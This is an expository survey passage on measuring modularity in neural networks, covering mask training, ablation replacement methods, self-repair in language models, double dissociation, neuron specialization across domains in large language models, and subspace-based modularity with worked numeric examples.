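Addition and multiplication shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers, which Csordás and colleagues take as evidence of some specialization. But the separation was limited. In the MLP, removing the addition weights left multiplication at 69% accuracy, while removing the multiplication weights ruined performance on both operations. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them probably removed many of addition's weights too. In the LSTM, removing either operation's weights also ruined performance on the other.

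The two additions, by contrast, show a clear double dissociation. Both sub-tasks are the same function, so the networks had learned addition twice, although the same result would be a success in a test of specialization. Sharing therefore depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on what the network had to compute. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because a standard network has no separate mechanism for routing data. The weights that carry numbers to a shared adder also transform them, so the network would have to learn to deliver both pairs in the same form.

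Spare capacity also seems to affect how much tasks share weights. In another experiment, an MLP learned to classify handwritten digits under a series of fixed shuffles of the pixels. Only the first layer had to change between tasks. The researchers froze the weights that each task used and let the next task use both those and the free ones. Less than 20% of the weights were shared while there were enough free weights, and sharing rose when they ran out. Sharing also rose when the researchers initialized the new masks to strongly favor old weights, so the network could share weights, but training did little to encourage it.

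### Rules and image classes

The next experiments tested reuse on tasks with explicit rules. SCAN is a dataset of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a sequence of moves. Networks trained on only some kinds of command usually fail on new combinations. Csordás and colleagues first trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of command, so that the weights could handle every combination. They then trained masks on restricted sets, one of which included "jump" only by itself. Each restricted set still illustrated all the rules, so a network that applied general rules should have kept the weights it needed for the missing combinations.

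Instead, accuracy on those combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask for the "jump" set removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than reusable rules. Similarly, in transformers trained on five kinds of problem from the Mathematics Dataset, including sorting and differentiation, masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones that followed the same rules.

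The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than in the double-addition task. The penalty removes every weight not needed for the restricted set, and producing "jump" by itself may take fewer weights than producing it reliably in a long sequence, even if the network uses the same rule for both.

In the last experiment, the researchers looked for specialization in image classifiers. They trained one mask on all ten classes of the CIFAR-10 photographs and then ten more, each with one class left out. They kept the output layer the same, so any difference came from the earlier layers. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network, and by almost 100% for some classes in the much deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed. When "airplane" was the missing class, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often have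 a blue background.

These drops may overstate how exclusive the weights were. During mask training, any picture the network assigns to the missing class counts as an error, so removing weights that favour that class helps reduce errors, even if other classes use those weights somewhat. The drops were smaller in a network trained without dropout, which agrees with the n-cut results of Filan and colleagues, whose dropout networks were more clusterable than those trained normally.

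### Penalty, seed and network size

If the penalty is too weak, masks keep unneeded weights and the sub-tasks appear to share more than they do, while too strong a penalty removes essential weights. Csordás and colleagues chose the penalty's strength, α, by training a mask on the full task. They raised α until accuracy began to drop, then lowered it slightly, aiming to keep, for example, more than 95% of the original accuracy. The amount of sharing was not very sensitive to the exact value of α. Béna and Goodman, who used masks to score specialization, instead fixed the share of kept weights at 5%. They checked that masks worked much better in trained networks than in untrained ones.

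Network size has a larger effect. Networks that are too small for their task share more weights. The measured sharing between addition and multiplication still changed with size among networks large enough to solve the task, so a percentage of shared weights means little without the network's size.

For each of 100 combinations of a small image classifier and a pair of classes, two masks were trained with different random seeds. The two masks had an average IoU of 93%, so the seed had little effect on which weights the method found.

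They also checked that the method could detect reuse where it existed. In a network trained on double addition, they copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then shared almost all their hidden weights, so the low overlap in the original networks was probably not an artefact of mask training.

### Later tests of specialization

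*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the evidence from masks as mixed, mainly because a later study, *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), reached a more favourable conclusion. That study tested whether networks split a task into parts when they learn only the combined task. In one task, the network had to find the odd one out among four images. In the other three, one shape was inside another and touching it. The researchers trained one mask for "inside" and another for "touching", then tested each on images that broke only one of the two conditions. They used two types of image network and BERT-Small, a small language model that had to judge whether words such as subjects and verbs agreed.

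In all 16 reported combinations of network type, task and sub-task, the masked network did significantly better on its own sub-task than on the other. Removing the same weights from the full network, a harder test, affected the two sub-tasks significantly differently in only eight combinations. For example, ResNet-50 seemed to use a small, separate set of weights to check whether shapes touched, but to count shapes in a more diffuse way. BERT-Small separated the sub-tasks more reliably if it had first been trained on general text.

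The way Lepori and colleagues chose their settings favours a positive result. For each sub-task they tried several learning rates, starting values and choices of layers to mask, and kept the combination that gave the largest difference in the removal test on validation data. As a control, they also ran the procedure on untrained networks, which did not show the expected pattern overall. However, three of the six ResNet-50 results did not differ significantly from this control.

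*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) found that specialization depends heavily on training. Instead of learning masks, the researchers silenced one weight at a time, measured the change in each task's output and kept the weights with the largest effects. Their MLPs performed five related calculations, such as a + b and a(a + b). They scored specialization by how far the importance of the selected weights was concentrated on single tasks. In the last of three blocks of hidden-layer weights, the median score was 0.28 after ordinary training and 0.88 with a strong L1 penalty. The first block remained much less specialized.

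### Later tests of reuse

Lepori and colleagues object that Csordás and colleagues did not look for the weights behind a general operation, such as "repeat" in SCAN. Their own experiments do not show whether such weights exist, because Lepori and colleagues looked for separate sub-tasks within one task rather than for one sub-task across several tasks.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, came closer to such a test. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols, including copying a string, reversing it, and swapping its first and last symbols. Their masks acted on neurons' activations rather than weights, and replaced each removed activation with its average value instead of zero. When they checked the method on small transformers with known circuits, it recovered every neuron correctly.

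The mask for copying was the smallest, and most of its weights were also in the other masks. The masks for swapping and for repeating a string could also copy, as expected if those operations reuse a copying module. However, overlap did not reliably predict what a mask could do. The masks for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlaps, with IoU between 0.36 and 0.42, but did worse on other operations than most masks. Combining two masks sometimes produced a new ability. Neither the "repeat" mask nor the "reverse" mask could copy a string and then repeat its last symbol, but the combined mask did so with 78% accuracy.

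Most pairs of masks had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, which is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two random masks that each keep a share p of the parts have an expected IoU of about p/(2 − p). The largest mask kept 39% of the activations, and two random masks of that size would score about 0.24. Smaller masks would score less by chance, so the same IoU can be above chance for one pair but not for another. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) compares its masks with random masks of the same size. Its masks keep or drop whole "experts", the blocks that some language models switch between, in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. Masks for translation into different languages shared far more experts than the random masks did.

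Masks can overlap more than expected by chance even if the network did not learn to reuse a module. *Double-Scoring* (2026) finds similar masks for similar medical-image tasks in a network whose weights were not trained for those tasks, though the authors call this evidence preliminary.

Shi and colleagues tested reuse more directly by connecting extracted subnetworks along new paths to rebuild a composite calculation, without retraining any weights. The parts were therefore reusable, but the researchers did the routing themselves, and Csordás and colleagues think routing is hard for networks to learn.

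### Weights that suffice and weights the network uses

Mask training succeeds if the remaining weights can perform the sub-task, even if the full network performs it in another way. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that, in language models with up to a billion parameters, about 10 million weights were enough to imitate a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone. This result does not show how much the full models rely on those weights.

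Csordás and colleagues tested for this problem by masking only the early or only the late layers. If a mask had created a new way of doing the task, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In most cases accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was the large MLP for double addition with its early layers masked, and they suspect that this network used several redundant paths at once.

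Another of their experiments supports that suspicion. The inverted masks in the table above also cut a pair's inputs and outputs. When the researchers restored the input and output weights that the full task needs and removed only the first pair's hidden weights, the MLP's accuracy was 7% on the first pair and 62% on the second. But when they left the input and output layers entirely unmasked, accuracy was about 90% on both pairs. Other hidden weights could evidently do the same addition, so the mask identified only one of several sets of weights that work. The test with different seeds doesn't rule this out, because it used a small image classifier instead of this network.

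A related result comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports 20 attempts to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, each changing only a random 1% of the weights. All 20 succeeded, although the random sets hardly overlapped. The experiment concerns which weights to train rather than which to keep, but it shows that the success of one small set of weights is little evidence that other sets would fail.

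One remedy is to score a mask on the parts it leaves out as well as the parts it keeps. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, a method that trains masks for weights and connections together. The training rewards masks that preserve the behaviour with few parts, and it also rewards them if the rest of the network performs badly without those parts. A mask that leaves out a redundant path therefore scores worse.

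Another objection is that a mask can only keep or drop whole weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that this favours functions that line up with single weights or neurons, although there is no particular reason to expect training to arrange them that way. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid the restriction by writing each table of weights as a sum of simpler tables, so that one weight can be split between components. Their test is also stricter. A mask shows that the network works with all the unneeded weights off at once, whereas their method requires it to work with the unneeded components off in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found that components in the attention layers typically spanned several heads.

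## What does removing part of a network show?

Ablation starts from a part of the network and tests what the network loses without it, whereas mask training starts from a sub-task. The part can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a cluster found from the weights, so ablation can test whether structural groups have their own functions. The result depends on what replaces the part's activity and on how the rest of the network responds to the removal.

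### What replaces the missing activity

The next layer still needs a number from a silenced neuron. Researchers use four kinds of replacement:

- Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the activation the neuron had on another input, chosen at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the activation from a closely matched input with a different correct answer.

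Suppose the inputs of the two-track network are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and we silence h1 and h2. Zero ablation makes y1 always 0. Mean ablation sets each neuron to 1/6, so y1 is always 1/3. Resample ablation makes y1 the correct answer to some other input. The average squared error in y1 is 0.167 with zero ablation, 0.056 with mean ablation and 0.111 with resample ablation. The largest error is three times the smallest, although all three methods silence the same neurons and leave y2 correct.

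The replacement value can also change which inputs a neuron seems to matter for. If we set only h1 to zero, the error is 0.167 when x1 is larger than x2 and 0 when x2 is larger, so h1 appears to matter only for the first kind of input. With mean ablation, the errors are 0.083 and 0.028. The second error is no longer zero because mean ablation sets h1 to 1/6 on inputs where it should be 0.

Ablation can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. In the two-track network, h1 and h2 are never both positive, but mean ablation makes both positive. A large network may behave erratically when given such combinations because they never occurred in training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, advise keeping activity close to normal. They particularly warn against zero ablation in transformers, where it changes the overall size of the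 residual stream more than the other methods do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as two doses of one intervention, which shift the same component by different amounts and sometimes push it outside its normal range.

### Double dissociation in the two-track network

To test a partition, we silence each group in turn and measure every task. Here are the average squared errors for two ways of dividing the hidden neurons of the two-track network, using zero ablation:

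| Silenced neurons | Error in y1 | Error in y2 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0.167 | 0 |
| h3 and h4 | 0 | 0.167 |
| h1 and h3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| h2 and h4 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The first two rows show a double dissociation. The last two rows come from the same network under a different partition, and removing either group harms both outputs equally. A failed test is therefore evidence against the partition, and another partition may still reveal modules in the network. The network may also have modules that no grouping of neurons would reveal, which is why Saha and colleagues ablate subspaces instead.

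The two rows of the table together are stronger evidence than either alone. If silencing one group reduces performance on task 1 but not task 2, task 1 may be more fragile, and any damage of that size might have the same effect. The reverse result for another group rules out this explanation.

### Do structural clusters matter for function?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used ablation to test the clusters that spectral clustering finds. They wanted to know whether groups of neurons perform sub-tasks that a person could understand. Checking this directly would take human judgement for every group, so they measured importance and coherence as proxies. A group is important if the network loses accuracy without it, and coherent if its neurons have something in common, such as a feature they all respond to or a class they all help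 to recognize.

The test of importance has five steps:

1. Cluster all the neurons using the weights, with k = 16, or k = 32 for networks trained on ImageNet.
2. Split each cluster by layer, because layers at different depths do different work. The pieces are called subclusters.
3. Silence one subcluster by setting all weights into and out of it to zero, and record the drop in accuracy.
4. Do the same for 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.
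5. Rank the subcluster among the 20 groups by the damage it causes.

The researchers then combined the ranks into a Fisher statistic. Each rank is converted to a number p between 0 and 1, with low values for the most damaging subclusters, and the statistic is the average of −log p. A subcluster contributes 3.69 (p = 0.025) if it does more damage than all 19 random groups, and 0.03 if it does less damage than all of them. If the clusters were no different from random groups, the average would be 0.98.

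They also calculated an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from a subcluster and μ is the average damage from its random groups. The measure is 1 if the two are equal, 0 if the subcluster does no damage, and at most 2.

For class-specific damage, one form of coherence, they took the largest drop in accuracy for any class minus the smallest. They repeated everything with clusters based on correlations between the neurons' activations. The main results were:

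| Network | Importance, Fisher (weights) | Importance, Fisher (activations) | Importance, effect measure (weights) | Class-specific damage, Fisher (weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

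In all five networks, the weight-based clusters included more highly important groups than expected by chance. Clusters based on activations did about equally well, so running the network on data gave no clear advantage.

The CIFAR-10 network has a Fisher statistic of 1.50 for importance, but its effect measure of 0.68 means that the typical subcluster mattered less than a random group. These seemingly conflicting results can both be true if some subclusters matter much more than others. For example, if 40% of the subclusters did five times as much damage as random groups and the other 60% did none, the Fisher statistic would be 1.49, because it gives the top ranks heavy weight. The effect measure would be 0.67, because no subcluster can score above 2 and most would score 0.

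Hod and colleagues count such a mixture as a positive result, since the clustering has found some specialized groups. That is reasonable if the aim is to find groups worth studying, but the mixture is weaker evidence that the whole network is modular, because most of the groups might do very little.

The class-specific results were mostly negative. In the MLPs, silencing a subcluster did not impair performance on particular digits more selectively than silencing random neurons did. The CIFAR-10 network was the exception, at 2.12, but its effect measure for class-specific damage was only 0.41. A subcluster could still perform a sub-task common to several classes, such as detecting a stroke that occurs in many digits.

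To look for shared features, the researchers generated an image for each subcluster that activated its neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can activate the whole group, the neurons in it probably respond to related things. Subclusters usually did better than random groups on this test. The largest gap between the two kinds of clustering was in the CIFAR-10 network, where the activation-based clusters had a Fisher statistic of 2.34 and the weight-based ones 1.46. The test probably favours activation-based clusters, because that method groups neurons that tend to vary together.

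Hod and colleagues also returned to the MLPs that add two digits shown side by side. The n-cut had not shown whether any cluster in these networks handled only one side, so they correlated the first-layer neurons with the pixels. Almost all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and this preference was clearer than in random groups of neurons. In this case the weights did indicate a division of labour, though the task was chosen to encourage one.

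However, importance alone is a poor sign of modularity. A group needed for every sub-task would be very important without being a separate module. The method also doesn't identify what a group does, so it cannot show that two groups do different things.

### Double dissociation without modules

A double dissociation is stronger evidence of modularity than importance is, but psychologists have long disputed whether it proves that a system has modules. In the best-known counterexample, *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, Plaut (1995) trained a network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network had feed-forward connections, which carry signals from input to output, and recurrent connections, which feed activity back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended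 less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore harmed abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections harmed concrete words more.

The network had no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although this pattern would usually be taken as evidence of them. It used both kinds of connection for both kinds of word, but to different degrees.

The two-track network shows how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. If we treat "inputs where x1 is larger" and "inputs where x2 is larger" as separate tasks, zeroing h1 destroys performance on the first task but leaves the second intact, and zeroing h2 does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation within one track. The two neurons divide the work, but few people would say that the network has two separate abilities rather than a single ability to find the difference between two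 numbers.

Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which they are the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose lesions harm two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the two effects is normally distributed. Among 1,000 random lesions, one or two would favour task 1 by more than three standard deviations, and a similar number would favour task 2 by as much. A researcher who reported only those cases would seem to have found two modules.

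Defenders reply that a double dissociation can support modules without proving them, if modules explain the pattern better than the alternatives do. Some modellers add that a large network with fully distributed processing should not produce robust double dissociations, and that apparent cases come from networks so small that single neurons matter. Plaut's network is consistent with this, because its two sets of connections did contribute differently. But it would be a mistake to infer what each set was for from the two kinds of word that happened to be tested. The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of a mind, and that researchers need to judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence.

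Researchers can deal with chance more easily in artificial networks than neuropsychologists can in patients. They can repeat a lesion on copies of the same network, compare it with many random lesions of the same size and report the whole distribution, as Hod and colleagues did for importance. Plaut's objection is harder to answer, because repeating lesions can't show that the chosen tasks match the network's own division of labour. Testing many tasks helps, because researchers can then check whether a label such as "abstract words" predicts results on tasks they didn't use to choose it.

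### Self-repair

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. We can add a backup neuron to the two-track network, in a later layer that receives x1, x2 and h1:

h5 = ReLU(x1 − x2 − h1)
y1 = h1 + h2 + h5

In the intact network, h5 is always 0. If we zero h1, h5 takes the value that h1 would have had, and y1 stays correct. Zeroing h5 alone changes nothing, so single ablations would suggest that neither neuron matters. Zeroing both makes y1 wrong whenever x1 is larger than x2.

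Language models show a partial version of this effect, called self-repair. Measuring it requires comparing a component's direct and total effects on a logit, the score a model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit of a chosen token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the component is ablated and later layers can react. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because losing a component might also disrupt the layers that rely on it.

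In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated a layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, later layers partly compensated in most cases. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit (score) of the leading answer, also reduced it less. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

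Other researchers had found similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused it, since dropout might teach a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model showed the behaviour despite being trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models processing ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

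Part of the repair comes from rescaling. Before it computes the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining signals larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication. The rescaling also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in a small model, among the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the rescaling amplified the remaining signals on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

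Another part comes from components that oppose each other. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this kind of opposition is already present in the intact model, so what looks like a repair may be an opposing component that has stopped responding.

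Counterweights explain only part of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the combined response of components that were neither removed nor in a set of heads known to suppress copying. The rest came from weaker suppression and from the final rescaling.

A small loss after ablation is ambiguous evidence about modules, because the removed part may do little or another part may have compensated for it. Removing parts together can distinguish these explanations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on GPT-2 small, in which three heads are mainly responsible for completing a sentence with the right name and eight others are known backups. When heads were ranked by the effect of removing each one alone from the intact network, a backup head had only a 60% chance of ranking above a head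 that was not a backup. When they were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed, the chance was 94%. By Lipson's definition, a head and its backup are strongly coupled because the effect of each depends on the state of the other, so they belong in the same proposed module.

### Specialization in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest test of this kind so far. Neuroscientists have found that the human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues asked whether language models divide their neurons in the same way. They tested six models with between 24 and 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from these four domains.

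Each task consisted of matched pairs of prompts with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons behind a task, the researchers gave every neuron a score:

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the model's preference for the correct answer responds to a neuron. A neuron therefore scores high only if it both reacts to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer. The score only approximates the effect of an ablation, but it can be computed for all the neurons at once.

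For each task they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on that task's alternative prompt. If domains have their own neurons, this should do more harm when both tasks come from the same domain. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains. The results for each domain's neurons were:

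| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was present in all six models and was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning. The design partly addresses Plaut's objection because the damage was measured on tasks that had not been used to select the neurons, and the domain labels still predicted its effects.

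The size of the drops depends heavily on the ablation method. Counterfactual ablation gives the model evidence for a wrong answer, which hurts accuracy more than giving it no evidence. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, it lowered accuracy within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for mean ablation and 6.2 for zero ablation. Within language, the drops were 19.6, 6.2 and 8.5 points, respectively. So formal reasoning seems to depend more on its top neurons than language does under counterfactual ablation, but less under zero ablation. All three methods lowered accuracy more within domains than across them, so the difference between within-domain and cross-domain drops is more trustworthy than the size of any single drop.

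The effect also depends on how many neurons are ablated. When the researchers ablated the top 5% in the same model instead of the top 0.1%, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. The specialization is concentrated in a small set of neurons and weakens as more neurons are included.

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, which could explain why they share neurons. To check, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks into four clusters by their shared neurons and compared these clusters with the four domains. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, this grouping scored 0.78. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts scored between 0.04 and 0.39, depending on the measure of similarity. Neuron overlap was still related to domain after they controlled for each of these measures.

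Han and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but almost none of the others. In this model, language was separate from the other tasks, but the three kinds of reasoning were not clearly separate from each other. They conclude that the pattern depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. The comparison supports this, but size could also explain the difference, since GPT-2 small is between about 200 and 1,000 times smaller than the other models.

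Many of the tasks have a similar format, which remains a concern. Eight of the 20 formal tasks are variations on the same arithmetic, with two or three numbers, in digits or in words. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. The controls compare the meaning and vocabulary of the prompts but not the form of the answers, and some of the shared neurons may help to produce a certain kind of answer, such as a number. However, the researchers report that arithmetic and computer code, which look quite different, shared more neurons than tasks from different domains did. They also note that an earlier study, which located neurons by a different method, found clear evidence of specialization for language but mixed results for reasoning.

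Judging by the overlap in their top neurons, the domains seem less like separate modules than they do in the ablation results. Two tasks from the same domain had an average IoU of 12.9%, so they shared only about 23% of their top neurons. Tasks from different domains had a low IoU of 3.0%, but this was still some 60 times the roughly 0.05% expected for random sets of the same size.

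## Can a network be modular when its neurons are not specialized?

The shared neurons that Han and colleagues found are evidence against modularity only if the neuron is the right unit for measuring it. Researchers can also divide a layer's activations into subspaces, which are sets of directions that need not line up with single neurons. Two computations can then use separate subspaces even if both involve every neuron.

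### Rotating a layer

Suppose we add a layer to the two-track network with two neurons, a and b, that simply hold y1 and y2. Silencing a destroys y1 and leaves y2 correct, and silencing b does the reverse. Now let the layer hold two mixtures instead:

n1 = 0.8a − 0.6b
n2 = 0.6a + 0.8b

This is a rotation by about 37 degrees, and the next layer can undo it:

y1 = 0.8n1 + 0.6n2
y2 = −0.6n1 + 0.8n2

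If y1 is 0.5 and y2 is 0.2, then n1 is 0.28 and n2 is 0.46, and the formulas return the same outputs as before, 0.5 and 0.2. But both neurons now respond to both tracks. Setting n1 to zero changes the outputs to 0.28 and 0.37, and setting n2 to zero changes them to 0.22 and −0.17. Each ablation damages both outputs, so no grouping of these neurons gives a double dissociation.

The two tracks are still separate along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.28, 0.46) are 0.5 times the first direction plus 0.2 times the second. Removing the part along (0.8, 0.6) leaves (−0.12, 0.16). The next layer then computes 0 for y1 and the correct 0.2 for y2.

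The rotation also changes the graph scores. Before the rotation, the graph of just the two neurons and the two outputs they feed has two separate pieces, with a Q of 0.5 and an n-cut of 0. Afterwards, each output has an edge of weight 0.8 to one neuron and an edge of weight 0.6 to the other. If we group n1 with y1 and n2 with y2, Q is 0.07 and the n-cut is 0.86.

This works because the layer is linear. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations just before a ReLU would usually change what the network computes. Single neurons therefore have a special role in some layers but not in others, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the hypothesis that networks encode information in neurons with the more permissive hypothesis that they encode it in linear subspaces, of which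 neurons are a special case.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues look for hidden separations of this kind. They multiply a layer's activations, h, by a square table of numbers, Q, to get new coordinates z = Qh. They then divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- At the unit level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. Each block is then a set of whole neurons.
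- At the orthogonal level, Q may rotate the activations, so the blocks are subspaces at right angles to one another.
- At the linear level, Q may be any invertible map with a limited condition number, which is the ratio between the most and the least that the map stretches any direction.

Each level includes the one before it. The linear level matters when two functions use directions that are not at right angles. If the layer above held a + 0.6b and 0.8b, the directions for a and b would be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart. A rotation could not give a and b their own coordinates, because rotations preserve angles, but a linear map that skews the space could.

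For recurrent networks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record the network's activations on trials of tasks A and B.
2. Train Q together with two linear readouts. One must produce the correct answers to task A from A's block alone, and the other must do the same for task B.
3. Freeze Q and run the original network on new trials. At every time step, convert the activations to z, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue.
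4. Measure the accuracy on both tasks.

The training only requires each block to be sufficient for its task. Nothing in it stops A's block from also carrying information that task B needs, so the ablation in step 3 is a real test. Its result goes into the double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each ablation should harm. C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the task it should spare. The index uses the smaller of S₁ and S₂ and the larger of C₁ and C₂, so one strong result cannot make up for a poor one.

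One of the tasks, which Mante and colleagues introduced in 2013, shows how the index works. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal tells it which of the two to report. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both. The average accuracies after ablation were:

| Ablated block | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
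| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6 points. The index is therefore about 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.28. Each answer is a choice between two options, so an ablation that reduced a network to guessing would leave it at 50% accuracy, a drop of only 37 points. An index of 0.28 is most of what was possible. But ablating the residual block lowered performance on both tasks, so the network also relied on activity that the map did not assign to either task.

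Only the linear level revealed this separation. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero for every block size the researchers tried.

### Multi-task recurrent networks

The main experiment revisits a result that Yang and colleagues published in 2019. They had trained single networks on many cognitive tasks and asked whether each neuron's activity varied more on one task than on another. For a pair of tasks, the fractional task variance of a neuron is:

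FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

V_A is the variance of the neuron's activity across trials of task A, and V_B is the same for task B. A neuron that varies only during task A scores 1, and one that varies only during task B scores −1. In some networks, the neurons fell into clusters by score, and silencing a cluster harmed performance on particular tasks. Whether clusters appeared depended on the activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activation. They appeared with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, but not with tanh, whose values range from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. Driscoll and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such networks might have functional structure that is not aligned with single neurons.

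To test this, Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks. They concentrated on two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They counted a neuron as specialized if its FTV was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its variance was more than three times as large on one task as on the other. By this standard 74% of the softplus neurons were specialized, but only 30% of the tanh neurons, which replicates the earlier finding. The double dissociation index gave a different picture:

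| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, grouped by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, ablating the neurons with the most extreme FTV harmed the other task as much as the intended one. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. After a rotation or a linear map, each ablation harmed its intended task considerably more than the other. The earlier observation about neurons therefore still holds, but it does not imply that tanh networks lack modularity.

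An answer counted as correct if it fell within 36 degrees of the right direction, so a random direction would be correct 20% of the time. An ablation that reduced a network to guessing would give an index of at most about 0.8. The softplus networks came close to 0.8, while the tanh networks reached a little over half of that.

In the softplus results, the best linear map found scored 0.70, while the best rotation found scored 0.73. Every rotation is a permissible linear map, so the true best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The search therefore does not always find the best map, and a low index could mean either that the network lacks modules or that the search failed.

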